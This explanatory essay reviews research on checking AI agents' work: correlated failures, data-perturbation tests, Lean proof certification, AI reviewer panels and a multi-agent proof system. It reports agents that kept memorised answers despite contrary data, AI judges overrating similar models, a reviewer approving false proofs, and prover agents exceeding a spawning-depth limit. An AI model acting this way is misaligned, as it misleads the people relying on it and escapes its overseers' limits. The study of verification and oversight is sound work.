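If programs fail independently, two or more should fail on the same input with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of such inputs at 127 in a million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

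The programs shared errors because their programmers had misunderstood the same things. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees when the three are in line. More than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. Knight and Leveson attribute the mistake to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. Programs from both universities also failed on the same inputs, so a common teacher can't explain the result.

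The count of 1,255 probably overstates how many errors a comparison would miss. A program had to produce 241 results for each input, and one wrong result counted as a failure, so two programs could fail on the same input but produce different results, which a comparison would detect. Comparing only the final launch decisions would catch fewer errors, because each decision is a yes or a no and two wrong decisions always match. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently, not that it is useless.

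AI agents have made extra versions cheap to produce, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with them in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. According to Shape of Code, coding agents from five companies wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would be expected on six inputs for Pascal, 57 for Python and six for Rust. The actual counts were 426, 424 and 424. These near-identical counts suggest that the errors come from the task rather than the language. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus report that combining versions still improved reliability on average, so agreement has some value, but multiplying the versions' failure rates together as if they were independent would be a mistake.

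A second program can instead check one narrow part of the work. An agent that edits a spreadsheet often writes formulas without calculating them, so it never sees their results. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes a commercial system that recalculates the spreadsheet with a separate program, after which a small trained model compares the values with the task. On 400 tasks, this check raised the number of correct spreadsheets from 359 to 365. Dastidar's model explains the small gain. Let p be the success rate without the check, c the share of errors it catches and r the share of caught errors that the system repairs. Let f be the share of correct results that it flags by mistake and b the share of those that the "repair" damages. The success rate changes by

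(1 − p)cr − pfb

Here c was about 0.20 and r about 0.75, and the evaluation found no damage from false alarms, so the gain is 0.1025 × 0.20 × 0.75, or about 1.5 percentage points. The catch rate was probably low partly because recalculating a formula gives its result but doesn't test whether it was the right formula. When the model that had edited the spreadsheet also did the comparing, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. These numbers are small, and they come from the company that sells the system.

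### Changing the evidence

An agent that analyses data can reach a true conclusion without using the data, because the answer may have been in its model's training data. The supermarket's agents may report that ice cream sells best in July whatever the sales records contain. A tester can detect this by changing the data and checking whether the conclusion changes too.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 questions about biological data from individual cells, such as which gene identifies a certain type of cell. They first chose a statistic that determines which answer the data support, such as the cell type with the highest average activity of a certain gene. They then made edited copies of each dataset, recomputed the statistic to confirm that each edit had worked, and gave every copy to the same agents with the same instructions. Three Claude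 models responded as follows:

| Edit to the data | Proper response | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the cells and genes and rename the labels | Keep the answer | Kept it in 98% of runs |
| Remove the evidence for the answer | Change the answer or report that the data can't decide | Reported the problem in 35% of runs, and usually gave the old answer anyway |
| Reverse the evidence so that it supports another option | Switch to that option | Switched in 61% of runs |

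The agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. The score fell to 41% when Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed. In one run, the benchmark gave full marks to an agent that noticed the gene in question was missing from the data and named it anyway because it was "the only option left".

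Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict between the data and well-established biology, so there is little sign that they were doubting the data as a good scientist might. Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names with meaningless codes so that the models could no longer rely on what they remembered. On the ten questions about genes, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, while accuracy on the original data barely changed. The agents could analyse the data, but their prior knowledge had often overridden the analysis.

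Studying a single run cannot replace this test, as Zhang and Li show with a short proof. For any run, two agents could produce exactly the same steps and answer even though only one of them would change its answer if the data changed. A judge who sees only the original run must give both agents the same score. In practice, two AI judges did poorly even when they saw edited runs, because they graded them against the original answer. They usually scored a run that followed the reversed data below one that ignored it.

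The edits must leave no other clues. During development, one agent worked out from a file name hidden in a compressed file that two genes had been swapped, so Zhang and Li began writing every copy, including the original, with the same program.

An agent can follow the evidence and still be wrong. Zhang and Li tested agents on four synthetic genetics problems, where the models could rely little on memory. They compared an agent's answer on edited data with its own earlier answer after applying the same edit to it, which requires no answer key. The agents' answers changed with the data about as consistently as repeated runs agreed with each other, but few were accurate. The supermarket chain could run a similar check by swapping the complete records of two shops and seeing whether their forecasts swap too. If they do, the program is using the records, though possibly badly.

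### Accepting a proof without trusting its author

Mathematics offers the strongest check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that the rules don't allow. The result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on how the author found the proof.

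On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with the AI model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. One day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The certification rests on four checks:

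1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own machines.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
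4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes such checks. All 175,187 parts of the code compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which a proof may assume without proving them. The axiom check matters because an author could otherwise add the conclusion as an extra axiom. Sutherland used an AI agent, Claude Code, to run the checks, but this weakens the evidence only slightly because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat them.

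The extra checkers guard against errors in Lean itself, whose kernel had a bug earlier in 2026. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that independently written checkers could share a mistake. Two of the checkers therefore come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is consistent. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

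### Checking that the theorem is the one people meant

Lean's kernel can't check whether a theorem's formal statement matches what its author claims in English. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ" is almost correct, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it is false.

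If a formal statement is false, the mistake will be noticed because nobody can prove it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, since its proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main result.

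Someone who knows the subject can read a short statement in minutes, but some statements are long. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions for the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, so one attempt to state it in Lean needs over 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of certain exceptional groups.

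In Yin's general account, every verdict rests on something the verifier takes for granted. A proof checker takes the theorem's statement for granted, so if an AI model wrote both the statement and the proof, the kernel has verified only that the proof establishes that statement. People still have to close this form of the requirement gap, but they can do it by reading the statement and its definitions instead of the whole proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, this reduced the reading from 17 million lines to a definition that experts had examined before Alpöge's proof existed.

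### What someone must be able to write down

All of these checks need a task whose structure someone can write down as an equation between two runs, a reference program, a predictable effect of changed data or a theorem. Someone also has to say in advance where the rule applies. Yin gives the example of a solver for polynomial equations up to the fourth degree, where a user can tell beforehand whether an equation belongs to that class. A promise to be right about "whatever the solver happens to solve" would be circular.

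Writing the structure down now takes much less time in mathematics. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But somebody still has to state the theorem before a proof is of any use, and when agents work on an open problem without a proof checker, no kernel rejects their mistakes.

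Outside mathematics, parts of a task can sometimes still be checked against a rule. Yin tested an AI model on fictional medical cases and checked its diagnoses of appendicitis against an established scoring rule with eight inputs. In one case, the model made a confident diagnosis without the laboratory results. Depending on the missing values, the score could be anywhere from 3 to 8, too wide a range to support the diagnosis. The rule could show that the model had been too confident, but not what was wrong with the patient.

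Similarly, the ice cream chain can require that the forecasts for all shops add up to the total order, that rearranging the records in the input file doesn't change the forecasts, and that swapping two shops' records swaps their forecasts. But it can't prove how many people will want ice cream on a Saturday in July, or write a rule for how cautious a good forecast should be.

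## Can agreement among AI reviewers show that work is correct?

Other AI models are the cheapest source of a second opinion on the parts of the ice cream forecast that no rule can test. Suppose the supermarket chain gives the finished forecast and the records behind it to three reviewer agents, each running a different company's model, and all three approve it. Whether this should reassure the chain depends on how often the three models make the same mistake, which the chain can't learn from their votes alone.

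### Two summers, one set of votes

Next summer, customers might want as much ice cream as the forecast predicts, or they might want 30% more because last year's sales records left out everyone who found an empty freezer. The reviewers read the same files in January in either case, so they cast the same votes with the same confidence. Any rule that turns those votes into a verdict on the forecast must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

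Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, turns this argument into a theorem about calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The calibration error, ECE, is the average size of the gap between the two. Let V be any estimate of this error that uses the model's answers, its confidence or other signals from the model, but no labels, meaning no verdicts from a source that counts as true. Theorem 7 puts a lower limit on how far V is off, on average, in the worst case:

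worst-case average of |V − ECE| ≥ min(L, 1)/2

L limits how sharply the gap can change with confidence level. If L is at least 1, the bound is 1/2. Calibration error always lies between 0 and 1, so ignoring the model and always guessing 0.5 is also never off by more than 1/2. No method without labels can guarantee a smaller error than that guess.

The proof compares two cases in which a model is 100% confident in every answer. If all its answers are right, its calibration error is 0, and if all are wrong, it is 1. The model's outputs are the same in both cases, so V is the same number in both and must be off by at least 1/2 in one of them. (Wang's version makes the model more accurate than its confidence by up to 1, which would need an accuracy above 100%. The argument works if the model is overconfident instead.) Wang applies the result to a second model that judges the first and to checks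 on whether a model's repeated answers agree. Using a more capable judge or more queries doesn't change the bound.

### How far the theorem reaches

Wang's theorem does not establish the paper's conclusion that self-evaluation without labels provides "exactly zero information about calibration". The theorem gives a worst-case bound, which means that every method fails badly in some possible world, but it leaves open how likely that world is. In Wang's own data, from three models on 14,042 exam questions, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Confidence correlated less strongly, at 0.39 to 0.53, with the size of the calibration gap, which is the theorem's subject. That comparison covered so few confidence levels that a real relation could easily have missed statistical significance.

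The theorem also assumes that both worlds are possible, but for some questions only one is. Freivalds' test of a matrix product uses no labels, yet it catches a wrong product almost every time, because arithmetic allows only one right answer. A judge that knows arithmetic, the law or a programming language can rule out some worlds in the same way. The argument is strongest when the reviewers cannot read or work out the answer, as with next July's demand.

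An approval also becomes informative once somebody knows the reviewer's record. Suppose a reviewer agent approves 90% of good forecasts and 40% of bad ones, and half of all forecasts are good. Its approval raises the chance that a forecast is good from 50% to 69%. This example does not contradict the theorem, because the 90% and 40% figures come from labels on earlier work.

Wang makes a similarly strong claim about pipelines, in which each step works on the output of the one before. If every step can magnify a small difference in its input by a factor of L, then K steps can magnify it by about L^K, and the number of labels needed to check the pipeline's calibration grows in proportion. With L = 2, checking an agent that takes ten steps would require 1,024 times as many labels as checking a single step. But the proof gives only an upper limit on the magnification, so it can't establish a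 minimum number of labels. Later steps may correct or ignore small differences, which would keep the number of labels needed low.

The evidence for exponential growth comes from simulated pipelines of up to five steps and one real pipeline of two, where the estimate of L was 2.16 times that of a single model. Another of Wang's theorems further weakens the claim by showing that if an auditor can choose which confidence levels to label, the number of labels needed no longer depends on L and so doesn't grow exponentially. The task is easier still for a supermarket that only wants to know how often its agents succeed. If it labels 400 randomly chosen jobs, the standard error of the success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points, however many steps each job took.

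### What agreement reveals when errors are independent

The argument that agreement shows correctness depends on an extra assumption about how reviewers err. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers when the right answers are unknown. The method estimates the answers from the votes, uses them to estimate each observer's reliability, reweights the votes accordingly, and repeats until the estimates settle. In the simplest case, the error rates can be estimated with algebra alone.

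Suppose three reviewers judge the same large pile of forecasts, half of them good. Write an approval as +1 and a rejection as −1. A reviewer with accuracy a, the same on good and bad work, gets the score

b = 2a − 1

which is 1 for a reviewer who is always right and 0 for one who tosses a coin. Suppose also that the reviewers err independently, meaning that on good work, and likewise on bad work, one reviewer's mistake says nothing about whether another is mistaken too. The correlation between the votes of reviewers 1 and 2 is then

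c₁₂ = b₁b₂

and the same holds for the other pairs. Now suppose that reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the forecasts, 1 and 3 on 68%, and 2 and 3 on 63.5%. Subtracting the share on which they disagree gives correlations of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.27. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the first reviewer's score:

b₁² = (0.48 × 0.36) / 0.27 = 0.64

b₁ is 0.8, b₂ is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and b₃ is 0.36/0.8 = 0.45. The reviewers' accuracies are therefore 90%, 80% and 72.5%, calculated without knowing any of the right answers.

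This is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because the equations have another solution, with every b negative and accuracies of 10%, 20% and 27.5%. In that world, every forecast that seemed good is bad and vice versa, but the votes are the same. The method chooses between the two worlds by assuming that the reviewers do better than chance, which is usually reasonable.

Independence is a riskier assumption. Suppose all three reviewers repeat the opinion of one source that is right 60% of the time. They always agree, so every correlation is 1, every b comes out as 1, and the method reports that each reviewer is 100% accurate. Nothing in the data gives the failure away, because three correlations are just enough to determine three unknown scores. A fourth reviewer would add a test, since independent errors require

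c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃

Two reviewers who copy each other would usually break this rule, but four who all copy one source would satisfy it, because every correlation between them would be 1. Models can copy a source without anyone intending it. For example, three models trained on much the same text may all use sales records as if they measured demand.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Researchers can measure how far real models depart from independence by using tasks that people have already answered. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 items from each of three collections. Each item had been labelled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as the right answer. In two collections, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations.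 In a fourth task, which had its own answer key, they chose the better of two chatbot replies.

Let k be the number of judges and φ the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula, which comes from survey statistics, gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of k correlated votes. On the main collection the correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. With the same correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

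| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction if judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (main collection) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same question with other texts | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is better? | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which chatbot reply is better? | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

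The predictions in the last column already account for some items being harder for everyone, to the extent that disagreement among the 100 people measures difficulty. The best single judge did as well as the panel or better, though identifying that judge also requires labels. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the panel's accuracy on the main collection fell to 69.2%.

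On the 319 items in the main collection where all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% on the rest. Agreement was therefore informative, and Wang's "zero information" doesn't describe such a panel. But the unanimous answers were still wrong on one item in eleven, whereas unanimous answers from independent judges would have been wrong on about one in 5,000.

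Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so the majority labels for those items may reflect popular opinion more than fact. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the figure may differ for newer models or when judging longer work.

More elaborate ways of counting the votes hardly helped. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the main collection, slightly below a simple majority vote, and its largest gain on any task was 0.8 points. It estimates each judge's reliability by comparing it with the other judges, so it counts a shared error as evidence that they are all reliable. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items gained 0.2 points on the main collection.

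### Why different developers are not enough

Choosing reviewers from different companies added little independence in Kohli's panel. The error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and the most similar was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern among more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even after the analysis controlled for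 company and architecture.

Some of this overlap may have innocent explanations. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer count as sharing an error. But the cause hardly matters to a supermarket that relies on reviewers, because they miss a tempting mistake either way. Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company as a judge and scored other models by whether they agreed with it. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected right answers to questions they got wrong themselves.

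A low correlation is also worth less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims get past both. Choosing a less similar pair, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%, but choosing a pair that each accept only 15% of false claims lowers it to 6.8%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. The experiments, on 15 models with publicly available weights, gave similar results. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models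 from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different probing method, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate reviewer is therefore probably a better choice for a chain than one that is less similar to the others.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared errors without labels. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so two models that both accept both claims share an error, whichever claim is true. This test is only a partial oracle, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one are also wrong, but their votes look the same as those of two models that are right. No amount of unlabelled data can separate these cases, since swapping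 the labels "true" and "false" changes none of the votes.

On three sets of harder claims, about a text's meaning or a film review's verdict, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their written answers were false. The test could prove only that 2% to 11% were false. On simple factual statements, such as comparisons of numbers, less than 3% of the statements both models accepted were false.

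On work that calls for interpretation, models can agree with each other far more than they agree with people. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic why pupils had gone wrong in 100 extracts from mathematics lessons. A pupil might have misunderstood an idea, made a slip or chosen the wrong operation. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.755 and 0.781 with each other but only 0.524 to 0.597 with the human verdicts. The models tended to diagnose a misunderstood idea where people saw another cause or too little evidence to tell. A stronger Google model with far more time to reason scored 0.594 with the human verdicts, no better than the weaker one.

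The two people who made the human verdicts disagreed on 29 of the 100 extracts (a kappa of 0.588) before settling their differences, so the study can't establish that the models were wrong wherever they differed from the people. It does show that three companies' models can share an interpretation that trained readers of the same material don't, though all three models worked from the same instructions and the same 17 examples. Similarly, a supermarket that asked three models why last year's forecast failed could get the same confident explanation from all three because they share an interpretation.

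### When every model fails

Instead of asking reviewers to approve one forecast, the chain could have several models each write one and then pick the best. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a limit on how well this can work. Let β be the share of tasks on which every model fails. Any method that returns one of the models' answers, whether by a vote, a judge or a program that sends each task to the most suitable model, is right on at most

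1 − β

of the tasks. When all the answers are wrong, choosing among them can't produce a right one. The limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer from parts of the old ones.

The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't reveal β. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions, and consider two possible sets of results:

| Question | Who is wrong in the first case | Who is wrong in the second case |
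|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | nobody |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases each model misses two questions and each pair misses exactly one question together, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. But a perfect selector scores only 75% in the first case, because no model can answer question 1, and 100% in the second. A majority vote would score 75% in the first case and 25% in the second, so a high score for a perfect selector doesn't mean that a majority vote will come near it.

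Chen measured β on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a collection of competition mathematics, so β was 0.052 and no selection among the models could score above 94.8%. The estimate is rough because there were only 17 such problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.030 to 0.081. A standard statistical model that reproduces the pairwise correlations predicts a β of about 0.02, so judging the risk from pairs of models would underestimate how often all the models fail by more than half.

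The best single model scored 83.6% on these problems, so a good selector could gain up to 11 points, but that gain is hard to achieve. On an easier mix of questions, Chen trained programs to predict from each question which of 15 models would answer it best, and none did noticeably better than always using the best model. Across all 455 groups of three models, majority voting scored on average 2 points below the group's best member on the easier mix and 10 points below on a harder set, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

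The form of the question greatly affects how often all the models fail together. Chen asked the same 79 graduate-level science questions twice, once with answer options and once without. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, there were 10 questions that no model answered correctly, as graded by a panel of five AI judges. When there are only a few options, at least one model in a large group will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck. Agents' work rarely comes with options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often a whole team of models fails together.

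### Where wrong answers scatter

Panels have done better in other experiments. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), one model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu had to choose among its answers. The usual method is to take the model's most frequent answer. Liu instead had models from several companies each solve the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions or each other's work, and chose the answer that most of them agreed on.

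On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the panel raised the number of right answers from 11 to 17, a gain of 20 percentage points. Only 17 problems had a right answer among their 12 solutions, so the panel could not have done better. When the model scored its own solutions, it got 9 problems right. The panel gained 7 points on a larger set of olympiad problems and 2 to 3 points on science and general-knowledge questions. It also matched or beat four models that other researchers had trained specifically to judge solutions.

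This fits with Kohli's results better than it seems to, because Kohli compared a panel with its best member, while Liu compared it with repeated attempts by one model. Errors are even less independent across repeated attempts, with an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.47 across models from different families. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the models differ widely in ability. In Chen's figures, too, three different models of similar accuracy beat three attempts by the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

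Agreement can also be stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. Suppose two independent reviewers are each right 60% of the time. If they can only approve or reject, they are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. Two wrong reviewers always agree in this case, so when reviewers agree, they are right 36 times out of 52, or 69% of the time. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that choose wrong answers at random will almost never give the same one. If they are also each right 60% of the time, an answer they agree on has a 99.96% chance of being right. In practice, wrong answers match more often than that. If two wrong models gave the same answer 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' data, an answer they agreed on would be right only 79% of the time.

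Liu's results follow this pattern. Four models gave the same answer on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and that answer was right 99.5% of the time. On multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Some of the unanimous errors came from habits the models shared, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required a different one.

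Open questions therefore make it more likely that every model fails, as Chen found, but less likely that the models fail with the same answer. When a panel solves an open problem, disagreement will thus more often warn of an error. A panel that only approves or rejects finished work loses much of that warning, because reviewers who misjudge the same work all give the same verdict.

Programs can also be compared by their outputs, even if their code differs. Liu had several models write a program for the same task and ran all the programs on the same inputs. When every program produced the same outputs, 95.2% passed a set of hidden tests, compared with 52.9% when the outputs differed. The tasks were short programming exercises, so the figures will probably be lower for something like a forecasting system.

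### Deciding whether an event happened

Settling bets in prediction markets is a task closer to ordinary office work. People bet on events, and somebody must decide afterwards whether each event happened. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models from different developers on 1,189 such questions. The models all read the same search results, and the market's official decisions served as the answer key.

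| Method | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority of three separate votes | 82.93% |
| Separate votes, weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Votes after the models read each other's arguments | 76.11% |

The best panel got only 12 more questions right than the best single model. The models' errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, probably in part because the models shared their evidence. If the search missed the decisive news report, no model could cite it. Discussion made the panels less accurate and the models less independent. Among the questions that both kinds of panel completed, there were 117 where the separate votes were right and the discussion was wrong, and only 37 where the reverse was true. Kota attributes this to models that were confidently wrong and persuaded the others.

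The panel was far more useful for sorting the questions. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. The overall score implies that the panel was right on only about 71% of the rest. A company could accept the first group automatically and send the others to a person. Kota measured the 97.87% on the same questions used to rank the answers by certainty, so the figure may be a little lower on new ones. Accuracy also depended on the kind of question. The panel was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of those about companies, where the evidence was often thin or the wording ambiguous.

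Kota could recommend automatic acceptance only because the official decisions showed how often a confident panel was wrong. The two-worlds argument applies to anyone who copies the rule without such a check, because a panel that is right 97.87% of the time when it agrees can produce the same votes as one that is right 70% of the time.

### Getting more out of a panel

The experiments suggest that the supermarket chain could improve its review by asking each of the three reviewers to forecast sales for a sample of shops before seeing the team's figures. Three separate forecasts of 410, 415 and 420 tubs for one shop would be harder to attribute to chance than three approvals. The reviewers also shouldn't read each other's reasoning before giving their own answers, and they should be about equally capable, because otherwise the best one working alone may do better than all three together.

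Reviewers also need different evidence. Three reviewers that all use last year's sales records will agree on a forecast that is too low, even if different companies built the reviewers. If one of them instead uses records of when each shop's freezers ran empty, its forecast should be higher, and the chain will have a reason to investigate.

A large panel seldom adds enough to justify the extra model calls. In Kohli's experiment, five judges provided 90% of the independence of all nine. Liu started with two models and called two more only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the accuracy of the full panel of four with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem instead of four.

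When the reviewers disagree, the purchasing manager can decide. The manager should also check a random sample of the forecasts that every reviewer approved, because voting can't reveal errors that all the reviewers share. Even a few of these checks show how reliable unanimous approval is, and they can help correct the panel's other scores. But when the forecasts are for next summer's demand, the manager, like the reviewers, has only the information available in January.

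## What happens when agents are the only judges of other agents?

A team of agents can work for days on a problem that no rule, reference program or proof checker can settle, with only other agents to review the work. The reviewers' verdicts then determine when the team stops and what it stores for the next attempt. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) documents such a system working on an open problem in coding theory. The three runs took 187 hours, cost $5,694 and produced 51,754 log entries.

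In the problem, Alice and Bob exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and Bob must still learn Alice's message. The open question is what share of their communication the adversary can erase before every scheme fails. Three mathematicians showed in 2022 that some scheme survives the loss of 3/5 and that none survives the loss of 2/3, but nobody knows where the limit lies between these values. Little of the relevant mathematics exists in Lean, so the agents wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

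### Three gates

A prover agent writes an attempt, with the help of search tools and further provers that it can start itself. The attempt then meets three gates, all of them run by language models:

1. Triage: a coordinator agent decides whether the attempt claims to be a complete proof, without judging whether it is correct. An incomplete attempt goes back to the prover with a suggested direction.
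2. Verification: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each review a claimed proof, and all three must approve it. If a reviewer crashes, runs out of turns or sends a reply that the system can't read, the system records that it did not approve. Engineers call this failing closed.
3. Extraction: another agent searches every attempt and every review for lemmas, which are small proven statements that may help in a larger proof. It may take only what the text both states and proves. A further agent drops or merges some of the lemmas and puts the rest in a library that later provers can search.

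Each run used a different model as the prover. Claimed proofs reached the second gate ten times with Gemini, twice with Claude and never with GPT-5.4.

### A crash recorded as a rejection

The three reviewers approved none of the twelve claimed proofs. The counts in the study imply this breakdown of their 36 reviews:

| Reviewer | Approved | Rejected after reading | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
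| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Eight of Claude's missing verdicts were replies that the system couldn't read, and two were errors from the interface between the system and the model. Even a flawless proof would have failed in those ten of the twelve cases. The runs finished normally and without a warning, and the stored results looked the same as if three reviewers had considered the proof and rejected it. Each rule was sensible by itself. Counting a missing verdict as a rejection prevents a crash from letting an unchecked proof through, and requiring a unanimous vote guards against a lenient reviewer. Together, however, the two rules meant that almost no proof could pass.

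The fault changed none of the twelve outcomes, because GPT-5.4 read and rejected every proof. But it would have made a correct proof count as a failure, and even much rarer faults would sometimes do the same. If each of the three reviewers independently failed to return a verdict 5% of the time, a correct proof would fail 14% of the time for technical reasons alone.

The remedy is to record abstentions separately from rejections. Xu and colleagues suggest treating any vote that includes an abstention as an error and alerting the operator immediately. Under a unanimity rule, one reasoned rejection is still enough to reject the work. If nobody rejects the work but one reviewer is missing, the system has no verdict yet and should run that reviewer again.

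A second safeguard also failed without any sign in the output. Provers were supposed to start further provers only to a depth of five levels. This limit held in the GPT-5.4 run, but the Claude prover reached a depth of eight and the Gemini prover 108. The developers had built the limit while working with one model. A safeguard like this needs to be tested with every model that will run under it.

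### One reviewer approves, another rejects

Gemini approved three purported proofs that the limit is exactly 2/3, and its review described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution to an open problem three times. Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models as critics protected the system.

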